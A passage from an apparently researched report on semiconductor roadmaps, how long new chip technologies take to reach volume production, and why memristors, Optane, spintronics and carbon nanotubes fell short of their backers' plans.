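The spin devices do much better in a different test, a cellular neural network, in which each cell exchanges signals with its neighbours until the grid settles, for instance on a stored pattern that resembles the input. A neuron-like cell has to accumulate inputs over time. CMOS needs a whole circuit for this, but a single spin device can do something similar through the gradual drift of a boundary between two magnetic regions. The spin devices therefore move much closer to the favourable corner of the chart, and the tunnel transistors improve greatly on CMOS.

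This result is encouraging for special-purpose chips, but it has little bearing on frontier AI. A cellular neural network is a small, locally connected design, and the comparison is with CMOS circuits of the same type. The benchmark does not test the large matrix multiplications of a language model or the memory traffic that limits its inference. IRDS describes estimation at the level of a whole architecture as "in its infancy", because researchers still have to extrapolate from very simple gates.

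Most of the devices in the comparison were simulated, since many do not exist yet. Simulations tend to leave out manufacturing flaws, while projections for CMOS rest on decades of factory experience. Factories are also now starting on the 2-nanometre generation of CMOS, so a device that narrowly beat projected 5-nanometre CMOS has to be assessed again.

IRDS concludes that none of the current alternatives is likely to replace CMOS entirely. It expects CMOS to remain the main basis of chips for the coming years, with room for new devices that add something CMOS lacks, such as memory that keeps its data without power. A new device would most plausibly come into use as an accelerator for one kind of calculation, although IRDS thinks it would probably have to be about ten times better than a CMOS version to justify adopting it.

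Newer editions have not announced a successor either. According to the outline of the 2024 edition (IRDS, 2024), the Beyond CMOS chapter has the same goal as in 2023, which is to survey and catalogue candidates and identify the obstacles they face. The edition's chapter on measurement, *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2024 Metrology* (Obeng, Mansfield and colleagues, 2025), was not published until 2025. The 2024 edition's introductory documents include a two-part tutorial on packaging, or joining several chips into one unit, with a focus on AI. IRDS has since added a 2025 update. The 2023 benchmarks are still the natural reference for comparing candidates, although they are now three years old.

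### The mainstream plan: silicon until at least 2038

The most influential schedule for mainstream chips now comes from imec, a Belgian research centre that works with TSMC, Intel, Samsung, Nvidia and the chip-equipment maker ASML. 3D InCites' *3D Integration Themes Become a Reality at IEDM 2024* (2025) calls it the industry's generally accepted roadmap. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* describes the latest version.

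Generation names such as "2 nanometre" or "A10" (10 ångströms, or 1 nanometre) no longer correspond to any dimension on the chip. Gate pitch and cell height are more informative. Gate pitch is the distance between neighbouring transistor gates, and cell height is the height of the standard blocks from which designers assemble logic. The last column gives their product, a rough measure of the area that a piece of logic takes up.

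| Generation | Expected date | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Pitch × height (nm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | Now | 48 | 132 | 6,336 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5,175 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 4,116 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 3,360 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2,688 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 1,950 |

The gate pitch stops shrinking at A10 and barely changes afterwards. Most of the later gains come from shorter cells, which chip-makers can achieve by stacking transistors. A CMOS circuit uses two kinds of transistor, which now sit side by side. In a complementary field-effect transistor (CFET), one sits on top of the other. Imec regards this design as the leading candidate for A7, though chip-makers could also stay with nanosheets for another generation. In later versions, chip-makers would make the layers separately and bond them together.

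All of these transistors are CMOS, so imec's schedule to 2038 includes no move to a different kind of switch. Any alternative would have to compete with silicon that is still improving.

The improvement is slow, however. By the rough measure in the table, logic becomes about 3.2 times as dense between N2 and A3, which means it doubles about every seven years. Moore's law, the industry's old rule of thumb, was a doubling about every two years. GPUs have improved much faster than that, as Del Sozzo and colleagues found, because their makers also use larger chips, simpler number formats and better designs. A new technology has to beat the whole GPU, so a slowdown in transistors helps it less than it may seem.

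Roadmap dates also slip. At the start of 2025, 3D InCites reported that imec expected CFETs in 2031, but imec's 2026 roadmap puts them at A7 in 2033. TSMC, the largest contract chip-maker, plans to start volume production of A14 in late 2028, so most A14 output will come in 2029 or later. Predictions that shrinking is about to end have been unreliable too. Merritt (2017), in *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*, reported on an IRDS paper that predicted the combined shrinking of gate pitch, wiring and cell height would last only until about 2024. Imec's roadmap now shows both gate pitch and cell height shrinking until about 2030.

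Imec's roadmap does include new technology around the transistor. Imec expects future processors to combine logic, memory, power circuits and optical connections in a single package, with AI as the main source of demand. Optical links would then enter frontier AI as components, on the same schedule as ordinary chips.

### The Department of Energy's efficiency targets

The US Department of Energy has set goals well beyond what this schedule can deliver. It wants microelectronics to become 100 times as energy-efficient within a decade and 1,000 times as energy-efficient within two. Meeting the 10-year target would require efficiency to double about every 18 months, and would leave only a tenfold gain for the second decade. The 20-year target requires a doubling about every two years on average.

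Smaller transistors will provide only a small part of this gain. If the energy of each operation fell as fast as the area in imec's table, efficiency would rise about threefold by 2038. That assumption is generous, because supply voltages now fall very slowly and signals still have to travel along wires. Reaching even the first target would still require at least another thirtyfold improvement from other sources.

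Designers could achieve much of that within CMOS by shortening the distance between memory and processor, using fewer bits per number and building more specialised circuits. The alternatives in the first section of this report aim at the same gap, and the department's targets give public agencies a reason to fund them. But the targets are weak evidence about timing, since the 2023 benchmarks contain no device that would deliver such gains in ordinary logic.

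## How long does a new chip technology take to reach volume production?

A technology's readiness level doesn't indicate when it will reach volume production. But chip-makers have taken several new technologies from laboratory to factory since the 1980s, so we can look at how long each took and which steps were slow.

### From one working device to a full factory

Researchers start by making a few transistors or memory cells, measuring them, changing the recipe and trying again. They spend most of their time finding out why a device doesn't work properly. Intel went through this when it replaced the leaking insulator under the transistor's gate, which was by then only five atoms thick. Its engineers wanted a "high-k" material, which can be thicker and still let the gate control the transistor. According to *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau et al., 2007), every candidate worked poorly for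 the first two years because electric charge got stuck in it. The coating methods caused this by leaving tiny gaps, and the team fixed it by building up the material one layer of atoms at a time. The new transistors then switched too slowly, until the team replaced their silicon gates with metal ones.

A laboratory can publish results from its best transistor, but a chip needs billions that behave alike. Researchers therefore build an array, a grid of many copies, to find out how much the copies vary and whether neighbours disturb one another.

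The array then has to move to a commercial production line, which makes chips on silicon wafers 300 millimetres across. Researchers often work on coupons, small pieces of wafer, and *Innovating at Speed and at Scale* (Gottscho, Levine et al., 2022) calls transferring a recipe from coupon to wafer "extraordinarily complex". Factory machines run one process within narrow limits, and their owners restrict experiments for fear of a breakdown. Chip-makers also normally heat the wafer after making the gate, and few suitable metals could withstand this, so Intel had to add the metal after the heating. Some of the materials that might succeed silicon are at this stage now. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel shows 300-mm fab-compatible integration of 2D transistor contacts and gate stacks*, researchers have studied transistor channels a few atoms thick for years, and the main challenge is to put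 them through a 300-millimetre line without damage.

Once the process is fairly steady, engineers write the process design kit. *Development of a Predictive Process Design kit for 15-nm FinFETs* (2020) describes the kit's main contents, which include layout rules and formulas for the unwanted resistance and capacitance of each wire. Engineers have to measure many devices to get the formulas right, and a change to the process can make them wrong again.

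Designers can then order test chips, and each attempt takes months. Making the wafers accounts for more than 75% of a chip's production time, according to *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022), a doctoral thesis. If each attempt takes four months, a team gets three a year. Intel's first full test of its high-k transistors, in January 2006, was a memory chip with more than a billion of them. Memory is a good test because its cells are small, dense and identical, which makes defects easy to count. Intel had working processors a year after that test.

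Yield learning is the search for what makes some chips fail. Engineers trace each type of defect to a machine, a chemical or a design feature, fix it and run more wafers. The most accurate images come from electron microscopes, which are expensive and slow.

A chip that works when new may fail in its second year, so manufacturers test for reliability. Standard tests include burn-in (running chips under stress to expose early failures), temperature cycling and humidity tests (*FAB-Bench*, 2026). A new material has no service history, so engineers must learn how it wears out before they can design a test that speeds up the wear. John Suehle of NIST, the American standards agency, told Physics Today that people had thought high-k materials would never be commercial, because trapped charge made transistors drift over time (*Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium-based transistors*, 2008).

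The last stage is adding factory capacity. Intel began high-k production at two plants in late 2007 and planned to add two more the next year. It could expand quickly because it already owned the factories and most of the machines. A newcomer with an unusual process would have to persuade someone to build a production line before many customers had tried the product.

### Why large chips are a hard place to start

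A simple formula relates yield to chip size. Suppose defects land at random on a wafer, with an average of D per square centimetre. A chip with area A then has A × D defects on average. If a single defect ruins a chip, the share of chips that work is

Y = exp(−A × D)

At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, a chip of 1 square centimetre has a yield of exp(−0.5), or about 61%, and a chip of 8 square centimetres has a yield of exp(−4), or about 2%. A 300-millimetre wafer would therefore produce nearly 400 working small chips out of roughly 640, but only one working large chip out of about 65. At that defect density, only the small chip is worth selling. Reducing the density to 0.1 would raise the yield to 90% for the small chip and 45% for the large one.

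Defects tend to cluster, so large chips do somewhat better than the formula predicts. Designers can also add spare parts, called redundancy. Suppose the large chip has 1 square centimetre of circuits with no spares and 70 identical cores of 0.1 square centimetres each, and is sold as a 63-core chip. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, about 98% of chips have seven or fewer bad cores. The circuits with no spares must be free of defects, which happens 61% of the time, so the overall yield is about 59%, compared with 2% without spare cores. Nvidia's H100, which is about 8 square centimetres, has 144 processing blocks, of which 132 are switched on in the product.

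Redundancy is harder to plan for a new kind of chip. A digital core usually either works or fails, so the factory can switch off those that fail. An analog grid may give answers that are slightly wrong, or that become wrong after six months, so the maker must decide how much error is acceptable in a customer's model. Adding spares for circuits that appear only once on the chip also takes up more area.

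New processes begin with high defect densities, so chip-makers prefer to start with small chips or repetitive ones such as memory. Frontier labs mostly buy large chips, and a company that starts with a large AI chip has to solve its process problems on the product most vulnerable to them. It could instead join several small chips in one package, which wastes less silicon because the factory can discard bad pieces before assembly, but the links between the pieces use extra energy and add delay.

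### Six technologies that made it

Most of the early dates in the table come from *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an essay on AI forecasting. It covers the first six major transistor improvements of the past 20 years that came to mind and gives the earliest prototype found for each. The search was not exhaustive, so some true starting dates may be earlier. The table leaves out one of these cases, immersion lithography, and adds 3D flash, which stacks memory cells vertically. The 3D flash dates come from Samsung (2013) and eWEEK's *Samsung Starts Mass Producing Faster 3D NAND Flash*. The first date for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints chip patterns with light of very short wavelength, comes from its pioneer, Kinoshita (2005). Where possible, the table also gives a later prototype that was much closer to the product.

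| Technology | What changed | First demonstration | Closer prototype | First volume product | Years from first demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strained silicon | Stretched or squeezed crystal, so that current flows more easily | 1991–92 | – | 2003 | About 12 |
| High-k metal gates | New insulator and gate materials | 1967 | 2003 | 2007 | 40 |
| FinFET | Gate on three sides of an upright silicon fin | 1987 | 1998 | 2011 | 24 |
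| Gate-all-around transistor | Gate on all sides of the channel | 1988 | – | 2022 | 34 |
| 3D flash | Memory cells in vertical stacks | About 2006 (start of Samsung's development) | – | 2013 | 7 |
| EUV lithography | New light source and optics for printing patterns | 1985 | 2006 | 2019 | 34 |

The time to volume production depends heavily on the starting point, so the same technology can be used to argue that development is slow or fast. High-k metal gates took 40 years measured from the first transistors that used metal oxides as insulators, about 11 from Intel's own research in 1996, and only four from Intel's first complete transistors in 2003.

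The right-hand dates are also optimistic, because they record when the first company started production. Samsung began making gate-all-around transistors in 2022, but SemiAnalysis' *The Future of the Transistor* reported that yield problems had delayed high-volume chips to 2024. TSMC, which makes most AI chips, started in 2025. IEEE Spectrum's *Intel and Micron Move 3-D NAND Into Production* described competitors starting production of 3D flash in 2015, about two years after Samsung. For an AI lab that depends on TSMC or wants a second supplier, the dates in most rows would be a few years later.

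### Gargini's rule

Paolo Gargini, who chairs IRDS and directed technology strategy at Intel, has a rule of thumb that a new chip technology takes about 15 years to reach the market (McLellan, *The Gargini Roadmap for Semiconductors*, 2017). He allows about ten years for universities and laboratories to do the research, then about five for chip-makers and equipment suppliers to perfect the technology and bring it to market. He thinks more money can buy people and equipment but usually can't shorten this much. Gargini's *IRDS Industry Cooperation Update* (2025) similarly directs researchers to the part of the IRDS roadmap that looks 10 to 15 years ahead, and developers to the part that covers the next five.

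The rule is much too optimistic if the count starts at the first demonstration. The six lags have a median of 29 years, and only strained silicon and 3D flash took less than 15. However, Gargini counts from the start of organised research. His own examples, in Semiconductor Digest's *Look Now for Answers in the Next Decade*, each took a little over a decade: strained silicon ran from the early 1990s to the early 2000s, and high-k metal gates from the mid-1990s to just after the mid-2000s. FinFETs also fit, since a Berkeley group began its funded work in 1997 and Intel started production in 2011. Intel's high-k work roughly matched the expected split between research and development, with about seven years of the first and four of the second.

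EUV lithography took 22 years to reach volume production, even counting only from 1997, when Intel and its partners took over the American research and ASML began its own programme.

Part of a long lag can be time spent waiting for a need. Chip-makers had little reason to adopt the FinFET while flat transistors still worked, or the gate-all-around transistor while the FinFET did. An alternative to the GPU might have a shorter wait, because demand for cheaper AI computing already exists. But that demand would shorten only the waiting, and high-k took years of active development.

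A more serious weakness is that all six technologies succeeded. A rule drawn from them can estimate how long a successful technology usually takes, but not how likely a new one is to succeed. Memristors and carbon nanotubes have also had more than ten years of research, without the same success.

The rule helped some engineers make a good prediction. At a 2015 course that McLellan attended, academics presented carbon nanotubes and tunnel transistors as candidates for 5-nanometre chips. Two industry experts, from IBM as he recalled, replied that FinFETs and copper wiring had each taken about ten years to get from academic success to mass production, so nothing on the academics' list would be ready before about 2025. The 5-nanometre generation did use FinFETs. Sri Samavedam of imec, quoted in the AI forecasting essay, gives a longer estimate of about 20 years from demonstrating a concept to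 manufacturing it. If he is right, any new switch in volume production by the mid-2040s probably exists in a laboratory today.

### Why EUV took 34 years

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a wafer, and light of a shorter wavelength can print finer details. Older deep-ultraviolet machines use wavelengths down to 193 nanometres. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light, which air and glass absorb, so the light has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off nearly perfect mirrors.

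Hiroo Kinoshita, then at the Japanese telephone company NTT, printed a first pattern with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography in 1985, but the audience did not believe him when he presented it the next year. VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, reports that Bell Labs staff proposed a similar method to the US government in 1986, and that reviewers thought silicon chips would never need details as small as 0.1 micrometres. By 1990, AT&T had printed details of 50 nanometres (0.05 micrometres), according to the review *EUV Lithography*. The principle was therefore fairly well established 29 years before the first product.

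In 1997 a task force of the American industry consortium SEMATECH ranked EUV fourth among competing lithography methods, behind those that used X-rays, electrons and ions. When the US Department of Energy stopped funding its EUV programme, Intel led a group of companies, EUV LLC, that committed $250 million to keep the national laboratories working on it. *Making EUV* (VerWey and Hofman, 2022), a history from ASML, records several target dates that the industry missed.

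| Target | Who set it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Machine ready for a factory in 2004 | EUV LLC | The group closed that year, having delivered a prototype |
| New kind of lithography in volume production by 2005 | The industry roadmap | Chip-makers stretched the older machines instead |
| EUV in volume production in 2006 | Jos Benschop, head of ASML's EUV work | The first products came out in 2019 |
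| Production machines by 2009 | ASML, Nikon and Canon | Canon and Nikon gave up, and ASML shipped its first in 2013 |

The light source caused the longest delay. A laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second, twice each, turning them into a plasma that emits the light. With a weaker source, each wafer needs a longer exposure, so a very expensive machine makes fewer chips. ASML needed 250 watts to process 125 wafers an hour. Nanowerk (April 2014) put the actual output at 10 to 15 watts, enough for 5 to 7.5 wafers an hour if speed is proportional to power. The test machine at TSMC had also broken down. Later that year, according to Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited*, the light-source maker Cymer showed how to reach 250 watts.

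The rest of the industry kept advancing during EUV's delay because engineers kept finding ways to print finer details with the older light. ASML estimates that a 7-nanometre chip needs 34 lithography steps with the old machines and nine with EUV. The old method was slow and costly, but it worked well enough to make EUV less urgent in the early 2000s. In 2005 one conference speaker predicted that nobody would ever "print a wafer for profit with EUV".

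The price of a machine also rose, from the $15 million to $20 million that suppliers quoted in 2001 to $120 million for the first pre-production model in 2010. By 2012 ASML was short of cash, and its three largest customers rescued the project by buying shares and paying for research. Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC committed $1 billion each.

Chip-makers took years to make EUV machines useful after delivery. Benschop told Hofman that they needed one or two further generations to learn how to use EUV, because they also had to improve the masks that hold the circuit pattern, the light-sensitive coatings and the design software. Gargini had expected something decent around 2010, about when the first pre-production machine arrived, but Samsung didn't release the first phones with EUV-made chips until 2019.

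EUV's timeline is probably too pessimistic a model for a new AI chip, since few chips need an entirely new kind of factory machine. But EUV had advantages that no alternative to the GPU can count on. The whole industry agreed that it would need better lithography, its richest companies paid for EUV, and most of the rival methods had dropped out by 2005.

### New materials and existing processes

Gottscho and colleagues distinguish between combining familiar materials in a new way and introducing new ones. Both are difficult at a commercial factory, which runs near full capacity and whose operators don't want to change the manufacturing process. Introducing new materials is almost impossible for an outsider to arrange, because a stray metal could contaminate machines that other customers depend on.

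This distinction doesn't fully explain the six lags. FinFETs and gate-all-around transistors are mainly new shapes in familiar silicon, yet they took longer than strained silicon, which involves adding germanium. How much a technology disrupts the existing production line seems to matter more. High-k metal gates required new materials and a new coating method, but Intel told Physics Today that the change raised the cost of a finished wafer by only about 3%. The AI forecasting essay mentions a still faster case from disk drives. Makers of magnetic read heads went from a breakthrough to mass production in only about five years, largely because they swapped one thin film for another.

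A chip made on an existing, unmodified process can skip most of the early stages. Its designers start with the factory's design kit, go straight to test chips, and inherit most of the yield and reliability work. Google designed, built and installed its first TPU in about 15 months. A digital neuromorphic chip or a reversible circuit in ordinary CMOS could in principle get through the factory almost as fast, so its timetable would depend mostly on software, performance and customers.

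The analog accelerator in flash memory is an intermediate case. Factories already make the cells, but the design kit may not describe how they behave as analog weights. A small company can't easily get the factory to change its manufacturing process, so it has to measure thousands of cells itself, model how they drift and repeat the reliability tests for the new use. This work could add several years, even though the chip uses no new material.

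Under Gargini's rule, a new memory material or switch that enters serious research in 2026 would reach volume production around 2041, and one that already has ten good years of research behind it would do so in the early 2030s. These dates are for the first factory's first product, which would more likely be a memory chip or a phone part than a processor for frontier AI.

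## What happened to memristors, Optane, spintronics and carbon nanotubes?

Memristors, Optane memory, spin-based logic and carbon nanotubes all had prominent backers, but unlike the six technologies in the last section, they never filled the roles their developers intended. Some of this work still reached customers, usually in a much smaller role.

### Memristors

A memristor is a resistor whose resistance depends on the charge that has already flowed through it. The engineer Leon Chua argued in 1971 that such a component should exist, and in May 2008 Strukov, Snider and colleagues at HP's laboratories reported finding one. *The missing memristor found* describes a film of titanium dioxide a few nanometres thick between two platinum contacts. Part of the film is missing some oxygen atoms, and the gaps they leave carry a positive charge and make that part conduct well. A voltage pushes the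 gaps along the film, so the conducting part grows or shrinks, and it keeps its new size when the voltage stops.

The film behaves like two resistors in a row. If the film has thickness D and the conducting part has thickness w, the total resistance is

R = R_on × (w/D) + R_off × (1 − w/D)

A 10-nanometre memristor film with an R_on of 100 ohms and an R_off of 16,000 ohms has a resistance of about 14,400 ohms when its conducting part is 1 nanometre thick and about 1,700 ohms when that part is 9 nanometres thick. A circuit can read these two values as 0 and 1. The memristive effect grows with the inverse square of the film's thickness, so it is a million times stronger in a 10-nanometre film than in a 10-micrometre one.

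HP wanted to turn the memristor into memory, and in 2010 it agreed to collaborate with Hynix, a Korean memory manufacturer that is now SK Hynix. According to eWeek's *HP, Hynix to Collaborate on Memristor Memory Technology*, HP expected the chips to be 100 times faster than flash and use a tenth of the energy. Stan Williams, who led the research, thought memristors could replace both hard disks and DRAM, computers' main working memory.

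HP then repeatedly pushed back its product dates. The dates in the table come from Scientific American's *Flash in the Can*, eeNews Europe's *HP, Hynix delay memristor debut*, Brown's *How Atomic Scale Devices Are Transforming Electronics* (2012), AIwire (2014) and The Register's *RIP HPE's The Machine product, 2014-2016* (2016).

| Date of the statement | What HP expected |
|---|---|
| 2010 | A commercial chip in about three years |
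| October 2011 | A replacement for flash in summer 2013 |
| 2012 | Something "technologically viable" by the end of 2013 |
| June 2014 | First samples in 2015, and memory modules after that |
| November 2016 | A new kind of non-volatile memory in 2018–19, probably from another supplier |

In 2014 HP also announced The Machine, a computer built around a huge pool of memristor memory with optical links. Physics Today reported a target date of 2020, and Engadget (2015) reported that HP hoped to replace a data centre's servers with something the size of a refrigerator. A year after the announcement, HP switched the design to DRAM. "We way over-associated this with the memristor," said its chief technology officer, Martin Fink. Engineers finished a prototype in 2016, after HP's server business had become a separate company, HPE. HPE decided to use The Machine's technologies in other products rather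 than sell it as a complete system.

There are two explanations for the stall, one commercial and one technical. In Brown's 2012 interview, Williams said that "literally any foundry could make memristors tomorrow", and that the science and technology were easier than timing the launch, because memristors would take sales from Hynix's own flash. HPE later told The Register that SK Hynix had spent most of its investment budget on ordinary memory, leaving too little for memristors. But in 2014, according to Scientific American's *Transistor Successor Set to Bring on "The Machine" Age Soon*, HP and its partners were still searching for the right combination of elements and the right manufacturing process. Both problems were probably real, and HPE had reason to emphasise the commercial one, which reflected less badly on its research.

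Resistive memory (RRAM) still has a materials problem. In most RRAM, current flows through a thin conductive filament that forms and breaks inside an insulator. RRAM-Info, a trade news site, reports that the filaments form in a different place and shape each time, so the switching voltage varies. In November 2026 it described work at KAIST, a Korean university, that traced some of this variation to tiny bumps on the bottom electrode.

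Resistive memory nevertheless found a market as embedded memory, which is storage on the same chip as a processor. Chip-makers normally use flash for this, but flash is hard to add to chips below the 28-nanometre generation. According to its 2025 annual report, TSMC has resistive memory in volume production at 40, 28 and 22 nanometres. It has qualified a 12-nanometre version for consumer products and is developing one for 6 nanometres. Infineon (2022) announced that it would put TSMC's resistive memory into car microcontrollers, the small computers that run engines and steering aids.

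Other manufacturers are following. RRAM-Info's *Embedded RRAM* lists a GlobalFoundries process with volume production due in 2026 and a licence that Texas Instruments took from the developer Weebit Nano in December 2025. Two of Weebit's customers are testing working chips ahead of production in 2027. The business is still small, with Weebit's revenue at $10.7 million in its last financial year. Several companies are also trying resistive cells as analog weights for AI models, but the cells in volume production mostly store programs and settings.

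### Optane

The new non-volatile memory that reached HPE's servers came from Intel. Intel and the American memory manufacturer Micron had developed 3D XPoint, which Intel sold as Optane. Each cell contains a material that changes between a disordered state with high resistance and a crystalline state with low resistance, depending on how a pulse of current heats and cools it. The cells sit where perpendicular wires cross. Each has a selector, a layer that conducts only above a certain voltage, so a circuit can address one cell without a transistor beside it. A computer can therefore read or write small pieces of data, whereas flash must erase large blocks before rewriting them.

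Intel (2015) described 3D XPoint memory as "now in production" after more than a decade of research. Tom's Hardware's *Intel/Micron Introduces Revolutionary 3D XPoint Technology* reported that products were due in 2016. Most of the product figures below come from *英特尔Optane挽歌* ("Elegy for Intel Optane", 2026), published by the Chinese trade site CBINEWS.

| Claim in 2015 | What customers could buy |
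|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 times faster than flash | Storage drives that responded in just under 10 microseconds, roughly ten times faster than flash drives, and memory modules that responded in about 350 nanoseconds |
| Up to 1,000 times the endurance of flash | A late drive rated for 100 full rewrites a day, compared with 60 for Kioxia's special fast flash |
| Ten times as dense as DRAM | Modules of up to 512 gigabytes, about four times the largest common DRAM module |
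| Products in 2016 | First drives in 2017 and memory modules in 2019 |

The claims about speed and endurance were for the memory itself, not finished products. If reading a flash cell takes 80 microseconds and the drive's controller, wiring and software add 8, a cell 1,000 times faster cuts the total only from 88 to about 8.1 microseconds, an 11-fold gain. The memory modules avoided much of this overhead because they plugged in next to the DRAM.

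As main memory, however, Optane had to compete with DRAM, which responds in about 100 nanoseconds. In one mode, the server kept recently used data in DRAM and everything else in Optane. If the processor found its data in DRAM 90% of the time, and otherwise waited for both memories in turn (450 nanoseconds), the average access would take 135 nanoseconds. At 50%, it would take 275. The modules therefore worked well for programs that reuse the same data and badly for those that read data scattered across memory. In another mode, applications could control the Optane memory directly, but programmers had to adapt their software. The modules also worked only with certain Intel server processors, which further limited the number of buyers.

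Price was the larger problem. CBINEWS says that 3D XPoint always cost more than flash of the same capacity and less than DRAM, so customers were usually better off buying more flash or larger DRAM modules. IT Brew's *Intel finally shuts down its Optane business* (2022) says, by contrast, that Optane modules cost more than DRAM. By either account, few customers had a reason to choose them.

3D XPoint also fell behind flash in density. Flash manufacturers deposit a tall stack of layers and then etch holes through many of them at once, so extra layers add fairly little cost. 3D XPoint needed separate patterning steps for each layer of cells. 3D XPoint chips went from two layers to four, while leading flash chips went from about 48 layers in 2015 to 176 in 2020. Higher sales might have lowered the cost, but Optane needed a lower price to reach those sales.

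Micron, whose factory made the Optane chips, left the business in 2021. It judged the market too small to justify further investment, and the half-empty factory was costing it more than $400 million a year. Texas Instruments bought the building and refitted it for other products. Intel began winding down Optane in July 2022 and wrote off $559 million of inventory. IT Brew reports that the business never made money.

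Intel's earnings release, quoted in The FPS Review's *Intel Announced That It Is Winding Down Its Optane Memory Business*, called Optane "a leading technology" that did not match the company's strategic priorities. According to The Register (2022), chief executive Pat Gelsinger linked the decision to wind it down to CXL, an open standard that lets a server attach extra memory of ordinary kinds. Intel had already agreed to sell its flash business in 2020, and it announced the Optane news alongside quarterly results that Smith (2022), in *Intel To Wind Down Optane Memory Business*, called "brutal". The last Optane memory modules were due to ship in late 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel schedules the end of its 200-series Optane memory DIMMs*.

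AI has since created a use for this kind of memory. CBINEWS estimates that the stored record of a 64,000-token conversation takes up about 4 gigabytes in DeepSeek's R1 model, so a thousand such conversations would need about 4 terabytes. Operators move idle records from GPU memory to DRAM and then to flash, but frequent writing wears flash out. CBINEWS argues that Optane's endurance and quick small writes would have suited this work well, and notes that Intel stopped developing it in the year ChatGPT came out.

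The memory shortage of 2026 has not brought Optane back. Manufacturers returned instead to DDR4, the previous generation of DRAM, according to Roach and Alcorn (2026), *Production of DDR4 memory and motherboards is restarting amid unprecedented memory shortages*. DDR4 had factories, designs and millions of compatible machines, while 3D XPoint no longer had a production line. Kioxia sells fast flash for some of the same uses, and Samsung is reportedly reworking its own version. Intel's current chief executive has hinted at a return to memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO hints at return to the memory business*, but he raised the idea of stacking memory with processors, not reviving 3D XPoint.

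### Spintronics

Spintronics uses the spin of electrons as well as their charge. Its main component is the magnetic tunnel junction, which has two magnetic layers separated by an insulator about a nanometre thick. Electrons cross the insulator more easily when both layers are magnetised in the same direction. One layer's magnetisation is fixed and the other layer's magnetisation can flip, so the junction stores a bit as a low or high resistance and keeps it without power. In spin-transfer-torque memory (STT-MRAM), a strong current through the junction flips that magnetisation.

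In 2000 IBM and Infineon expected magnetic memory (MRAM) to be on sale as early as 2004. Freescale sold the first commercial chip in 2006, and it held only 4 megabits. Supporters hoped MRAM would become a "universal memory" that would replace DRAM and flash, but its cells remained too large and expensive to compete with either in bulk storage.

The embedded market was easier to enter because magnetic cells, like resistive ones, are built above the transistors, so a factory can add them without redesigning its silicon. In 2025 TSMC qualified magnetic memory for car chips at 16 nanometres, with fewer than one chip in a million failing after a million write cycles. It is developing a 12-nanometre version for cars and a fast 5-nanometre version. Its researchers have also shown a cell in which the writing current flows beside the junction instead of through it. Their newest design, still a laboratory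 result, cuts the cell size by 48%.

The Nanoelectronics Research Initiative hoped to demonstrate, by about 2020, a switch that could replace the CMOS transistor, and spin logic was one candidate. In 2018, Intel researchers including Nikonov and Young proposed one of the best-known spin logic devices, in which an input voltage flips a magnet and a second material converts the magnet's state back into a voltage. They calculated that it could switch with 10 to 30 times less energy than CMOS. Laboratories have tested parts of such devices, but nobody has built a useful processor from them.

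Memory succeeded partly because it requires much less of the device than logic does. A magnetic junction's high resistance is typically only two or three times its low resistance. That is enough for memory, because ordinary transistors at the edge of the grid detect the difference and turn it into a clean signal. A logic gate has to drive the next gate itself, and the signal may pass through dozens of gates, so logic designers usually want a transistor that carries at least 10,000 times more current when on than when off.

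Writing a magnetic cell also takes much more time and energy than switching a logic gate. A write that takes 100 microamps at 0.5 volts for 10 nanoseconds uses 500 femtojoules. That is 10,000 times the 0.05 femtojoules used by the illustrative CMOS switch in the roadmap section, which took under a picosecond. The difference hardly matters in a car's microcontroller, which rarely rewrites its stored program, but it matters in a processor, whose gates switch billions of times a second. Intel proposed using a voltage to avoid the large currents, but this depends on materials that are much less mature than the tunnel junction.

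### Carbon nanotubes

In a nanotube transistor, several tubes lie side by side between two metal contacts, and a gate above them turns the current on and off. The tubes are so thin that the gate controls the channel well even when the channel is very short. Electrons also pass through the tubes with little scattering, which allows a strong current at a low voltage.

Groups at Delft and IBM made the first nanotube transistors in 1998. Around 2011, the emerging-devices group of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) singled out carbon-based electronics for faster development. In 2014 IBM told MIT Technology Review that it aimed to have nanotube transistors ready soon after 2020. Its simulations suggested that nanotube processors would be five times as fast as silicon ones at the same power. The 5-nanometre chips of 2020 still used silicon transistors.

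In October 2014, a few months after announcing its nanotube target, IBM agreed to pay GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its chip factories. IBM continued its nanotube research. But in addition to the problems with the device, the company no longer had its own production line for manufacturing it.

Three technical problems have held nanotubes back. The first is purity. About a third of the tubes that form naturally are metallic, so the gate can't switch them off. A chip with 10 billion transistors of six tubes each has 60 billion tubes. If 99.99% are semiconducting, 6 million are still metallic. Even at 99.999999%, 600 are.

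The second problem is placing the tubes. They start out as a tangled mixture, and a chip-maker has to lay them parallel and close together without letting them bundle. A transistor with five tubes carries about a sixth less current than a neighbour with six, and a designer has to allow for the slowest transistor on the chip.

The third problem is doping. Silicon manufacturers make the two kinds of transistor that CMOS needs, n-type and p-type, by replacing a few of the crystal's atoms with other elements. Doing this to a nanotube damages the structure that gives it its advantages. Researchers instead make the two types by using different contact metals or coatings, but n-type nanotubes tend to change in air.

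A team at MIT, working with the chip company Analog Devices, worked around all three problems in one machine in 2019. Its 16-bit processor, RV16X-NANO, had more than 14,000 nanotube transistors and ran a program that printed a greeting. The team found that metallic tubes, the impurity, disturb some combinations of logic gates much more than others, so it avoided the sensitive combinations. This lowered the required purity from 99.999999% to 99.99%, which suppliers could already provide. The team removed bundles with a rinsing step and used two metals and two oxide coatings to make both types of transistor.

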